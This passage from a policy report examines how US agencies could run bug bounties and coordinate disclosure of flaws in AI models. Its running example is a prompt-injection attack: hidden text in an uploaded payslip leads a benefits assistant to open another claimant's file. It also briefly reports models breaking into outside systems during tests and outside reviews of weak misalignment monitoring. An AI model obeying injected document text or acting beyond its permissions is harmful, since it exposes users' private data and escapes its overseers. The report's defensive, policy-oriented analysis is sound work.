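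In such a case, waiting for the slowest developer would let that company postpone publication indefinitely, while publishing after the first repair would expose customers of the developers that have not yet fixed the flaw. A reasonable compromise is to set one publication date for all developers at the start and extend it only for a developer that shows progress. The benefits agency's researchers should not try the payslip attack on rival products, because their permission covers only the assistant. They can send the rival companies a description so that each can run its own test.

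Adversa also argued that developers should fix the flaw in the software around the model rather than in the model itself. *Policy Pulse* warns that a company would misdirect such reports if it sent everything labelled an AI vulnerability to its model-safety staff. A report on the payslip attack should therefore name the control that failed, here the reseller's file permissions, as well as the model that followed the instructions in the text.

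Even with ordinary software, it is hard to tell whether a repair has worked. A later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that PaperCut, a maker of print-management software, released an emergency patch in August and replaced it with a stronger one the same day, after working with outside security firms. With a model, the developer might cut the payslip attack's success rate from 60 to 5 per cent, but an attacker who kept trying would still probably succeed. The next version of the model could also undo the improvement. A disclosure case for a model should therefore close only when the attack fails an agreed test, and reopen if the attack works on a later version.

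### Which bodies can order action

| Body | Whom it can order to act | Whom it can only ask or advise |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits agency | Its own staff, and its supplier as far as the contract allows | Other agencies, and a developer that has signed nothing |
| CISA | Civilian federal agencies | Suppliers, developers and the owners of certain defence systems |
| Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center | No supplier or developer | Those who own or supply the affected systems |
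| CAISI | Nobody | Developers |
| Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws | Nobody | Agencies and companies that choose to take part |

CISA has the widest power to give orders, but only to agencies. Directive 20-01, which made disclosure policies compulsory, requires an agency to tell CISA "immediately" about credible reports of new vulnerabilities in commercial products or services that are likely to affect others. The payslip flaw meets that test because the developer sells the same model elsewhere. The directive also requires agencies to set target times for acknowledging, assessing and resolving reports. CISA recommends three business days, seven days and 90 days respectively, but these are not binding.

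CISA's June 2026 directive set binding repair deadlines of 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The deadlines apply to contractors only through their contracts, which agencies must review for any needed changes. Each deadline depends partly on whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit. CISA lists these flaws by CVE number, which many flaws in models never receive.

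In August CISA added guidance that the CVE catalogue is incomplete and that agencies should still repair web application flaws that have no CVE number. *Policy Pulse* points out that this answers programme owners who dismiss a finding because it has no number. The guidance would help a researcher who found that changing a web address opens another claimant's conversations. It less clearly covers a model's tendency to obey hidden text, so the benefits agency should not count on the directive to set a deadline for retraining.

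CISA's authority over disclosure also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a law that defines one as an attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control". The payslip flaw fits this definition because, by obeying, the assistant defeats the rule that claimants see only their own files. A wrong appeal deadline does not fit, because it defeats no security control. A jailbreak may fit, depending on whether a model's refusal to answer counts as a security control.

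Agencies can receive reports through CISA's shared platform. The service initially checks whether each report is valid and lets CISA track disclosure activity across civilian agencies (CISA, 2025), which could help CISA notice when two agencies receive reports of the same attack on one model. The platform can also support a bounty, according to CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Platform Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The agency sets the scope and duration and pays the rewards.

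Directive 20-01 does not apply to national security systems or to certain systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs that department's disclosure programme. It checks outside researchers' reports and passes them on for repair, but it has no general power to make a commercial developer change a model. If a military benefits office uses the same assistant as the civilian agency, CISA and DC3 both need to know about the payslip flaw.

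CAISI cannot order repairs, but it works with the companies that can make them. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering pre-deployment evaluations and other research. It also works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under its voluntary arrangement with OpenAI, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user, by combining ordinary software vulnerabilities with weaknesses in the AI. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

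That speed shows how useful an established contact can be, but the benefits agency can't count on the same response. CAISI's staff had built a working attack on OpenAI's own product, and OpenAI had already agreed to work with them. The payslip report might instead reach the developer through a reseller that has no contact on the developer's security team. The agency could ask CAISI for an introduction, though CAISI could decline. H.R. 10180, a House bill introduced in August, would set requirements for some government agreements on AI and might eventually give CAISI a firmer role.

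In July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and their Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts published advice for suppliers on receiving vulnerability reports, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. The guide is not binding, but the benefits agency could require its reseller to follow the main steps by writing them into the contract.

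### Gold Eagle

The newest federal channel for reports is Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026 under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and help decide which to repair first.

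Treasury leads the Gold Eagle initiative, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Companies are not required to report to it or follow its advice.

A month later CISA and Treasury introduced the software that checks whether each report is valid and removes duplicates. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that reports meeting CISA's requirements then open cases in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform where the person who found a flaw, the affected companies and the coordinators can work together. Carnegie Mellon built the original version. CISA planned to launch a successor, VINCE-NT,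 in September and to require it for all reports to CISA after 17 November 2026. An agency that wants CISA to act on a report should therefore check which portal CISA requires.

Security specialists disagree about how much the clearinghouse will help. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a service that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). But she thought CERT/CC had too few analysts for the job, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and wanted CISA's staff and partnerships rebuilt instead.

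Better sorting also does little to help a vendor that has no time to make repairs. By late August 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 2,300 vulnerabilities that its models had found in open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 421, about 18 per cent. That figure may understate progress, because some reports may have been recent and Anthropic may not have heard about every repair. It still suggests that faster discovery can leave maintainers with a longer queue of repairs.

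#### Does it accept flaws in AI models?

There appears to be no published rule on whether Gold Eagle accepts reports of flaws in AI models. The executive order refers to software vulnerabilities, and CISA describes the service as handling "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", meaning reports produced with the help of AI. For traditional disclosure, CISA tells people to keep using VINCE. How a report is handled therefore probably depends on both the kind of flaw and how someone found it.

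| Finding in the benefits assistant | Does the law's definition of a vulnerability cover it? | Would Gold Eagle accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| A web address that opens another claimant's conversations | Yes | Probably, if AI helped to find it |
| Hidden text in a payslip that exposes an address | Probably | Unclear; the faulty file permissions are the better candidate |
| A wording that gets the model to answer a forbidden question | Arguable | Doubtful |
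| A wrong appeal deadline | No | Almost certainly not |

A model is software in the ordinary sense, so Treasury and CISA could accept a report of the payslip attack without changing the order. But a service designed to match software flaws might not detect that two differently worded prompts exploit the same weakness. Until the government publishes a rule, the benefits agency should report the flaw directly to CISA and use Gold Eagle as an extra channel.

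A separate public record of AI flaws would be useful whatever Gold Eagle accepts. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network were among the companies and advocacy groups that asked NIST for an AI equivalent of the CVE catalogue, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Such a catalogue could give the payslip flaw one number across all six agencies if its entries recorded the model, the surrounding software and the conditions in which the attack worked.

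#### Liability and confidentiality

A company that reports a flaw to the government may worry about lawsuits, regulators and the loss of trade secrets. A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats and defences. Wiley Rein warned in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Lawyers for the agency and its reseller therefore need to check whether Congress has renewed it and whether it covers what they plan to share, since a report on wrong answers may not count as information about a cyber threat.

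If the law doesn't apply, companies may have to rely on Gold Eagle's terms or on their contracts. The benefits agency's participation clause could permit the reseller to send accepted reports to CISA, DC3 and Gold Eagle even when they contain the developer's confidential information. Without that permission, the reseller might have to choose between warning the government and keeping its confidentiality promise to the developer.

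A database of many unrepaired flaws is also a valuable target. Moussouris raised this concern about VINCE, and it is more serious for attacks that consist of ordinary text. Someone who steals a description of a software flaw may still have to write code to exploit it, although AI can now do that within minutes, whereas the payslip can be uploaded as it is. The agency should keep the payslip on its own system, give it to the developer through a secure channel, and send the clearinghouse only what it needs to recognise the flaw.

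### When a government would rather keep a flaw secret

A government that learns of a flaw doesn't always want it fixed. If another country's foreign ministry used an assistant built on the same model, an intelligence agency could use the payslip attack to extract the ministry's documents until the developer fixed the model. Claimants at six US agencies would also be at risk until then.

The United States handles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Agencies with defensive, intelligence, military and law-enforcement interests use it to decide whether to tell a vendor about a newly discovered flaw or keep it for the government's use.

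Reports from outside researchers should not go through this process. Directive 20-01 forbids civilian agencies from submitting flaws received under their disclosure policies to this process or any similar one. CISA makes the same commitment for the reports it collects. Both rely on section 5.4 of the process's charter, which CISA interprets as exempting flaws that researchers report to get them fixed.

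The exemption leaves some cases uncertain. The directive does not bind certain military systems, so a Pentagon bounty might have to rely on the charter alone. An exemption for outside reports also may not cover flaws that the government finds itself. This could matter for Gold Eagle, which must find vulnerabilities as well as receive them. Treasury had to consult the Pentagon, through the director of the NSA, in setting up the clearinghouse, and the NSA both protects government systems and gathers foreign intelligence. The administration could remove much of the doubt by promising to tell the vendor about every flaw that Gold Eagle confirms.

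It is also unclear whether the process covers a model's behaviour. An official could argue that the payslip attack exploits no vulnerability, because the model is following instructions as its developer designed it to. That argument could keep the flaw out of the formal process while leaving an agency free to exploit it. If the process explicitly covered attacks through a model, officials would at least have to weigh the harm to other users.

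Agencies have a weak case for keeping secret the flaws that a bounty finds. CISA tells them to assume that if a well-meaning researcher has found a vulnerability, a malicious one may already have found it too. This applies especially to an attack that needs only a document and some invisible text. A bounty's rules can also limit secrecy by requiring the agency to notify the supplier within a day of confirming a flaw, and by letting the researcher publish after 90 days.

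### A timeline for the benefits assistant

Suppose a researcher reports the payslip attack on a Monday (day 0). Four other civilian agencies and a military benefits office use the same model, each through a different reseller. The developer has signed the benefits agency's participation clause, which contains the terms suggested earlier. The table shows what happens from the report to the public notice.

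| Day | Step | Owner | Deadline | Does an existing rule set it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report the attack, with logs | Researcher | On discovery | No; the bounty's rules |
| 1 | Confirm the flaw | Bounty operator | Within 7 days | No; CISA recommends it |
| 1 | Tell CISA | Benefits agency | Immediately | Yes, Directive 20-01 |
| 1 | Tell the reseller, developer and host | Benefits agency | Within a day of confirmation | No; the bounty's rules |
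| 2 | Warn the other five agencies | CISA for the civilian agencies, DC3 for the military office | Next day | No |
| 3 | Acknowledge the report | Benefits agency | Within 3 business days | No; CISA recommends it |
| 4 | Restrict the assistant to the current claimant's file | Reseller | 3 days after notice | No; the contract |
| 7 | Search the logs for earlier victims | Benefits agency | Within a week | In part; the agency must have a procedure but chooses the deadline |
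| 31 | Send a repair plan, or reasons for not making one | Developer | 30 days after notice | No; the contract |
| 46 | Decide whether to publish if the developer has not replied | CISA | From 45 days after first contact | CISA's policy permits publication but doesn't require it |
| 60 | Release a new version | Developer | As the plan promises | No; the repair plan |
| 61 | Retest the attack | Benefits agency | Next day | No; the agency's own schedule |
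| 90 | Publish a notice | Benefits agency, researcher and developer | 90 days after the report | In part; the agency may not ask for an unreasonable delay |

Only the agency has a binding deadline for passing on the report, and that deadline covers only the first notice to CISA. GSA's clause requires the supplier to notify the government within 72 hours, but only of material breaches of that clause. Without a participation clause, the agency could not enforce a deadline for the reseller's restriction or the developer's reply.

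Directive 20-01 requires notice to CISA once a report is "valid or credible", so the agency doesn't have to wait for a full set of trials. If the first ten uploads reveal six invented addresses, the agency should tell CISA the same day. The operator can then run 100 trials to measure the success rate and add the result to the case.

Finding the other five agencies may take longer than warning them. The developer knows which resellers buy its model but may not know which agencies they serve. CISA could ask every civilian agency whether it uses the model, or check the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish, if these name the underlying model. A standing list of models, versions and contacts would save several days. The list would need protection, because an attacker could use it to find where a stolen method might work.

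By day 4 the benefits agency should have contained the flaw, but the others may not have. Suppose the resellers for two of the civilian agencies refuse to change the file permissions without extra payment. CISA can direct both agencies to act, and they can turn off document uploads themselves while they argue about the price. The military office would need an order from its own chain of command.

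Staff searching for earlier victims should look for conversations in which the assistant opened a second claimant's file. A search for intruders would find nothing, because in the payslip attack nobody steals a password and the assistant opens the file with its normal permissions. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that federal definitions of an incident fit badly when an authorised AI agent causes the harm. If staff find real victims, the agency should treat the case as a data breach and tell them promptly, without waiting for day 90.

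Evidence of real attacks could also trigger reporting deadlines abroad. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products it covers to give authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Lawyers would have to decide whether the act covers a hosted model or only a product built around it. A successful test by an authorised researcher would not normally count as exploitation by an attacker.

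On day 61 the agency runs the attack 3,000 times on the new version, which takes a little over eight hours at ten seconds a run. Suppose the attack works 30 times, or 1 per cent of the time. It now succeeds much less often than before the repair, but the rate is still above the limit of one in 1,000 suggested earlier for flaws that reveal addresses. The agency should keep the file restriction in place, send the developer the 30 successful conversations and ask for a further repair.

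It can still publish on day 90 if all six agencies have contained the flaw. CISA considers a delay of more than 90 days hard to justify, and claimants should not have to wait until the model is perfect to be told. The notice should state which data the flaw could expose and for how long, what the agencies have changed, and how often the attack still works on the model. If a rival developer has shown that it needs another two weeks, the researcher could publish everything except the hidden text and hold that back for those two weeks.

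The agency should then run the same test on every later version. Suppose a new version arrives on day 150 and the attack works 8 per cent of the time. The agency should reopen the case and warn CISA the same day, but it would have no reason to wait another 90 days before publishing. Attackers could already have read the method by then, so the other agencies would need to know at once that their file restrictions are again the main protection.

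## Mandatory or voluntary participation

In the payslip-flaw timeline, the reseller and the developer had to meet deadlines because they had signed the benefits agency's participation clause. Without a law or policy behind the clause, either could have refused. "Mandatory" can refer to four separate duties, although people usually describe the government's choice as one between a mandatory bounty and a voluntary one.

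### Four duties

A rule could require an agency to run a bounty, a supplier to permit testing, a supplier to repair what testers find, or an agency to wait for a test before it adopts a model. Any of these requirements can exist without the others. If an agency must run a bounty but cannot require its suppliers to permit testing, it can test little beyond its own web pages and open-weight models. Testing may never happen if suppliers must permit it but no agency has to run a bounty. A duty to repair helps only with flaws that someone has found, and a test before adoption loses much of its value when the developer releases the next version.

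| Rule or proposal | Must the agency run a bounty? | Must the supplier permit testing? | Must the supplier repair flaws? | Must testing come before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1542 (law) | No, only design one | Only where the department finds a clause appropriate | No | No |
| GSA's AI clause (in force) | No | Yes, for automated government tests | No evident deadline, but the agency can suspend use | No |
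| Contractor disclosure bill | No | Not clearly; it must accept reports | It must address reports | No |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | No | No; it must report what it knows | No evident duty | No |
| Federal hacking tests (voluntary) | No | No | No | No |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | No | Yes, by the National Security Agency | Generally, if the agency recommends it | Yes, with exceptions |

None of these would require an agency to run a bounty. The two bills aimed at government contractors mainly concern sharing information, which is a lighter duty than letting outsiders attack a product.

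Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced their bill, S. 5601, on 29 September 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. It would apply to companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A covered company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. A large reseller that trains no models could therefore be covered. Covered companies would have to describe their security practices in each bid, recertify that information every 90 days, and report an acute national security risk within 72 hours.

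Under the Senate bill, companies would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. This period starts when the company discovers that the problem is material, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). If a customer complains in May and the company's engineers decide in July that the complaint matters, the seven days begin in July. That delay would be harder to defend if an outside researcher had measured a 60 per cent success rate, but the bill gives outside researchers no role. A milder amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would provide voluntary guidance for AI contractors on threats from their own staff.

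The contractor disclosure bill would give outsiders an unpaid role. The *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the White House budget office 180 days to review federal contract language and recommend changes. Contractors would then have to invite reports of security vulnerabilities and deal with them. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2025) presented this as holding contractors to what agencies already do. An agency head could waive the requirement, and the Pentagon would update its purchasing rules separately, according to Congress.wiki.

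The House passed the bill in March 2025. In the Senate, an earlier version left committee in November 2024 and went no further, as CyberScoop's *Senators take another swing at vulnerability disclosure policy bill for federal contractors* reported. Warner and Senator James Lankford reintroduced it in May 2025, and the legislative tracker PolicySoup still listed it in committee in June 2026. The House and Senate versions will both lapse if Congress doesn't pass one before its term ends in early January 2027. Even if enacted, the bill would cover only part of what the benefits agency needs. The reseller would have to provide a channel for reports on its filters, but the requirement wouldn't extend to the developer's model, which isn't the reseller's own system, or to errors such as a wrong appeal deadline, which aren't security vulnerabilities.

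The government's tests of models' hacking ability are voluntary. The White House finished a framework for them by August 2026, and it invites developers to take part but doesn't require them to, as Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The tests measure whether a model can break into other systems, so they wouldn't show whether someone can use a payslip to break into the benefits assistant. In June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that companies had a responsibility to be careful with models that people could turn into weapons, as Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, but the framework also lets those companies decide whether the government tests their models.

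AI developers may have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. Ten days after the president ordered the voluntary framework, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot judge how well it has worked.

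Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to make reviews mandatory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the NSA 30 days to review a powerful model before its release or after a substantial change, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would cover release to anyone, not only to government buyers.

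### The case for making suppliers permit testing

The argument for mandatory participation combines claims about suppliers' incentives, what outsiders can find, contracts and who benefits.

#### Suppliers gain little from publicised flaws

A published flaw takes up a supplier's staff time and may drive away customers, while an unreported one does the supplier no harm until someone exploits it. The obvious objection to making participation mandatory is that AI companies have invited a good deal of scrutiny without any legal duty. Several pay bounties. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team and kept no veto over their published risk analysis,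 according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Companies that volunteer can still decide what the public sees. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which began under older terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported his argument that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals move faster.

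That is a plausible reason to keep research methods secret, but it would not justify hiding that a model gave a wrong appeal deadline, since disclosing the error would not help a rival train models. The claim about incentives is therefore more persuasive for publication than for testing. It is also more persuasive for the reseller than for the developer, since a little-known reseller attracts few researchers and may not run its own bounty.

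#### Outsiders find what in-house teams miss

The Pentagon's DC3 spent a year inviting defence contractors to open their systems to outside researchers. PubKGroup's *Defense Completes First Year-Long Contractor Bug-Hunting Session* reports that 41 small and medium-sized companies took part in the pilot, which HackerOne ran. Researchers filed 1,015 reports, and 401 of them, nearly ten per company, identified flaws that needed repair. About 40 per cent of the reports were therefore valid, compared with about 11 per cent for Hack the Pentagon. The companies had volunteered, so they probably paid more attention to security than the average contractor, yet researchers still found flaws their staff had left open.

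The pilot is limited evidence for an AI bounty. It covered ordinary computer systems, and nobody compared the researchers with in-house testers who had the same time and money. The published totals also don't include how many of the 401 flaws the companies repaired.

The evidence from AI developers is more recent but less direct. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap when they had to put together a complete set of records for METR, an outside group that had found nothing itself. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, then found no other case of similar severity.

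METR's October 2026 review examined a different kind of in-house work, a risk report in which Anthropic argued that misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. In May, METR (2026) had similarly concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its case on the risks of automated research.

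These reviews show that informed outsiders can reach a different judgement from a company's own staff. They don't show that paid strangers would find more flaws in a model, because the October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and ran no attacks. The October review is also slight evidence against the need for a legal duty, because Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it and did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

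Small teams also miss problems. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and that auditors of large systems find problems mainly in the areas they have time to examine. A bounty could bring in hundreds of people, though each would have far less access. The two methods would probably find different flaws, so a company's cooperation with METR is a poor reason to excuse it from a bounty.

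#### Only a contract can lift the terms that bar testing

This claim is too strong. A developer can waive its terms voluntarily, as companies do when they adopt HackerOne's safe harbor. Congress could also bar companies from enforcing such terms against good-faith researchers, including those who test products the government never buys.

A contract makes the permission more dependable. A company can usually change a voluntary policy at any time, perhaps halfway through a bounty that is producing embarrassing results, but it can't change a signed clause without the other party's consent. However, a contract with only the reseller would not bind the developer, so a useful rule would have to require agencies to reject bids that lack the developer's signature. GSA moved in the other direction when it narrowed its flow-down requirement after industry objected.

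#### Other buyers share the benefit

The benefits agency's bounty would cost $210,000 under the earlier budget. If it saved the agency an expected $150,000 in breaches and corrected payments, the agency would have no financial reason to run it. But if five other agencies used the same model and each saved $60,000 from the repairs, the total saving would be $450,000, more than twice the cost. No agency acting alone would pay for the bounty, because each would save less than the bounty costs.

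Shared benefits justify shared funding better than they justify a duty on suppliers. GSA could collect $35,000 from each of the six agencies and run one bounty, and each agency would gain more than it paid. The developer also has some reason to consider every customer's losses, because it could lose all six contracts. But that incentive works only if customers learn about flaws, and the developer may not want them to.

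The argument also depends on where the flaw is. Repairing the developer's model helps everyone who uses it, which strengthens the case for testing it. Tightening a reseller's filter helps only that reseller's customers, but weak scrutiny of the reseller's additions strengthens the case for testing them too. A duty that covered only the model or only the additions would miss flaws in the other.

### The case for leaving participation voluntary

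#### Prices and small firms

Suppliers could pass on the cost of a bounty. Congress.wiki raises this possibility for the contractor disclosure bill, but no one appears to have published a measurement of how much an outside-testing clause adds to a price. Much of the cost is fixed, so it is a larger share of small orders. If a reseller spends $60,000 a year on a test copy and on answering researchers, that is 3 per cent of a $2 million order but 30 per cent of a $200,000 order. A large company could also spread the $60,000 over many customers.

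DC3's pilot offers some evidence that smaller companies can cope, because all 41 participants were small or medium-sized. However, they had the support of a government programme and a bounty operator to run it. In 2024 DC3 opened a permanent version, also voluntary and free to the companies. But the defence industry has about 300,000 contractors, so the pilot reached only roughly one in 7,300, and the companies that did not join may be those least able to cope. The pilot is therefore better evidence for giving small firms government help than for imposing a duty on them without it.

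#### Slower adoption

The four duties affect adoption differently. A duty to permit testing need not delay adoption, since researchers can work on a model while the agency is using it, but a rule against using an untested model does. If a developer releases a version every month and each review takes 30 days, an agency that waits for every review is always about one version behind, or about two if reviews are extended by 30 days.

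Defence officials want faster adoption for military reasons, but delay can also harm security. If the developer trains a new version to resist the payslip attack, a 30-day review would leave claimants with the vulnerable version for another month. The agency could avoid this by rerunning its saved attacks, which would take less than two days, and then using the repaired version while fuller testing continues. A rule that treats every update like a new purchase would prevent the agency from switching early.

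#### Reluctant cooperation

A supplier that is required to take part can still cooperate poorly, for example by providing a slow test copy, sending every question to its lawyers and interpreting each term as narrowly as possible. By contrast, OpenAI's voluntary relationship with CAISI led to the repair of ChatGPT Agent within one business day. METR's access to Anthropic also expanded by agreement during 2026, from reading a risk report to working with internal tools, which is probably more than a law drafted a year earlier would have required.

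Voluntary access has gaps too, as the redactions showed, and compulsion doesn't always end cooperation. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Krell pointed out that the comparison is unflattering, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who follow decades of established practice. Banks cannot opt out of supervision when they dislike the findings, yet examiners and bank staff still work together. A participation clause can also prevent some kinds of minimal compliance by specifying the speed of the test copy, the number of accounts and a deadline for answering questions.

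#### More reports than suppliers can handle

If 3,000 defence contractors, 1 per cent of the total, had to take part and received reports at the pilot's rate, they would get about 74,000 a year, including 29,000 that identified valid flaws. Open-source projects already struggle with smaller numbers, and Anthropic knew of patches for only about 18 per cent of the vulnerabilities it had disclosed to them.

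Those flaws would exist whether or not anyone reported them, and a supplier that knows about 50 can at least repair the five worst first. The objection is stronger when low-value reports take up the time of the engineers making repairs, or when a stolen list of unrepaired flaws helps attackers. Both dangers grow if many suppliers start at once. They are good reasons to bring suppliers in gradually and keep the first bounties narrow, but weaker reasons to make participation voluntary.

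### Who can insist on a clause

Whether a supplier would leave depends on how much it needs the customer. Anthropic recently refused a term sought by the Pentagon, although that term concerned the use of its models, not testing. The company wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down after the department insisted on using the technology for "all lawful purposes", according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026).

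The department cut ties with Anthropic and labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation it normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The president also told civilian agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging unlawful retaliation, as MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* explains. A California court ruled against one designation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the other in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

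The dispute shows that a supplier will risk a great deal over a term it considers fundamental. Anthropic was one of four companies with Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that its stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future", in a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The dispute also shows that a very large buyer can find alternatives, since the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies by May. But the government has to pay to remove Anthropic's software from the agencies that used it, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* (2026).

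A testing clause should provoke less resistance because it leaves the developer's limits on use in place, and several developers already pay strangers to attack their products. If a company refuses the clause, the agency can buy from another bidder without penalising the company elsewhere. The harsher response in the Anthropic case could still make suppliers wary. A company that fears losing every federal contract over one embarrassing finding has a strong reason to keep researchers out. The clause should therefore state the consequences of a serious flaw, such as a repair plan or a suspension of the assistant, and rule out wider penalties for flaws the supplier repairs on time.

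The benefits agency has far less buying power than the Pentagon. If its order brought the developer $100,000 a year in profit and supporting bounties cost $300,000 a year, the developer would do better to lose the order than to accept a bounty clause. If ten agencies with similar orders all insisted on the clause, refusing would cost the developer $1 million a year. Accepting would cost less, because most of the $300,000 would pay for staff it would need however many agencies took part.

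Small agencies cannot easily organise a joint demand for a testing clause themselves, which is one of the better arguments for a government-wide duty. But if only one developer accepts the clause, it has no competition for those orders and can raise its price. GSA could reduce that risk by asking suppliers in advance whether they would accept the clause, and making it compulsory only for types of product where at least two suitable bidders would.

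### Intermediate designs

#### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to decide which contracts require testing is by their value, but value is a poor guide to potential harm. A $100 million threshold, as in the Banks-Gillibrand bill, would exclude a $2 million benefits assistant that can open every claimant's file. It could also exclude a model that a developer offers at a nominal price to attract customers. Contract value is a better guide to how much a supplier can afford, so it makes more sense to require testing based on risk and use contract value to divide the cost.

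| Use of the model | Duty to permit outside testing | Testing before use |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts internal notes without personal data | None, but the agency can invite the supplier | The agency's ordinary checks |
| Answers public questions without opening records | Yes, for its answers and safeguards | A short trial by caseworkers |
| Opens claimants' files, as the benefits assistant does | Yes, for the whole assistant and later versions | A limited bounty on a copy with invented claimants |
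| Stops or changes payments without a person's approval | Yes, with binding deadlines for containing flaws | No use until serious flaws pass a retest |

The agency could cap the supplier's share of the support cost at 2 per cent of the contract's annual value and pay the rest. If support costs $60,000, a reseller with a $2 million order would pay $40,000 and the agency $20,000. On a $200,000 order, the reseller would pay $4,000 and the agency $56,000. The cap would protect small firms without making their products less safe for claimants. The agency would also have to decide whether a small order justifies a full bounty or only a week of testing.

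Agencies need some discretion, but the phrase "as may be appropriate" in section 1542 gives them too much. A revised law could apply only to AI contracts and let an official omit the clause by giving a written reason. The agency would publish that reason unless it was classified. A lack of willing bidders could be an acceptable reason, but a supplier's general dislike of outside testing should not be.

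#### Exempting companies with their own bounties

A developer that already runs a good bounty might reasonably object to a second one. The agency could write ten sample findings, including the payslip attack, a wrong appeal deadline and a biased request for documents, and ask which would qualify for payment under the company's published rules. If six would qualify, the agency should exempt the developer for those six kinds of flaw and cover the other four in its own bounty. This would avoid paying twice for the same work and reveal gaps that could go unnoticed if the developer only made a general promise of "equivalent" testing.

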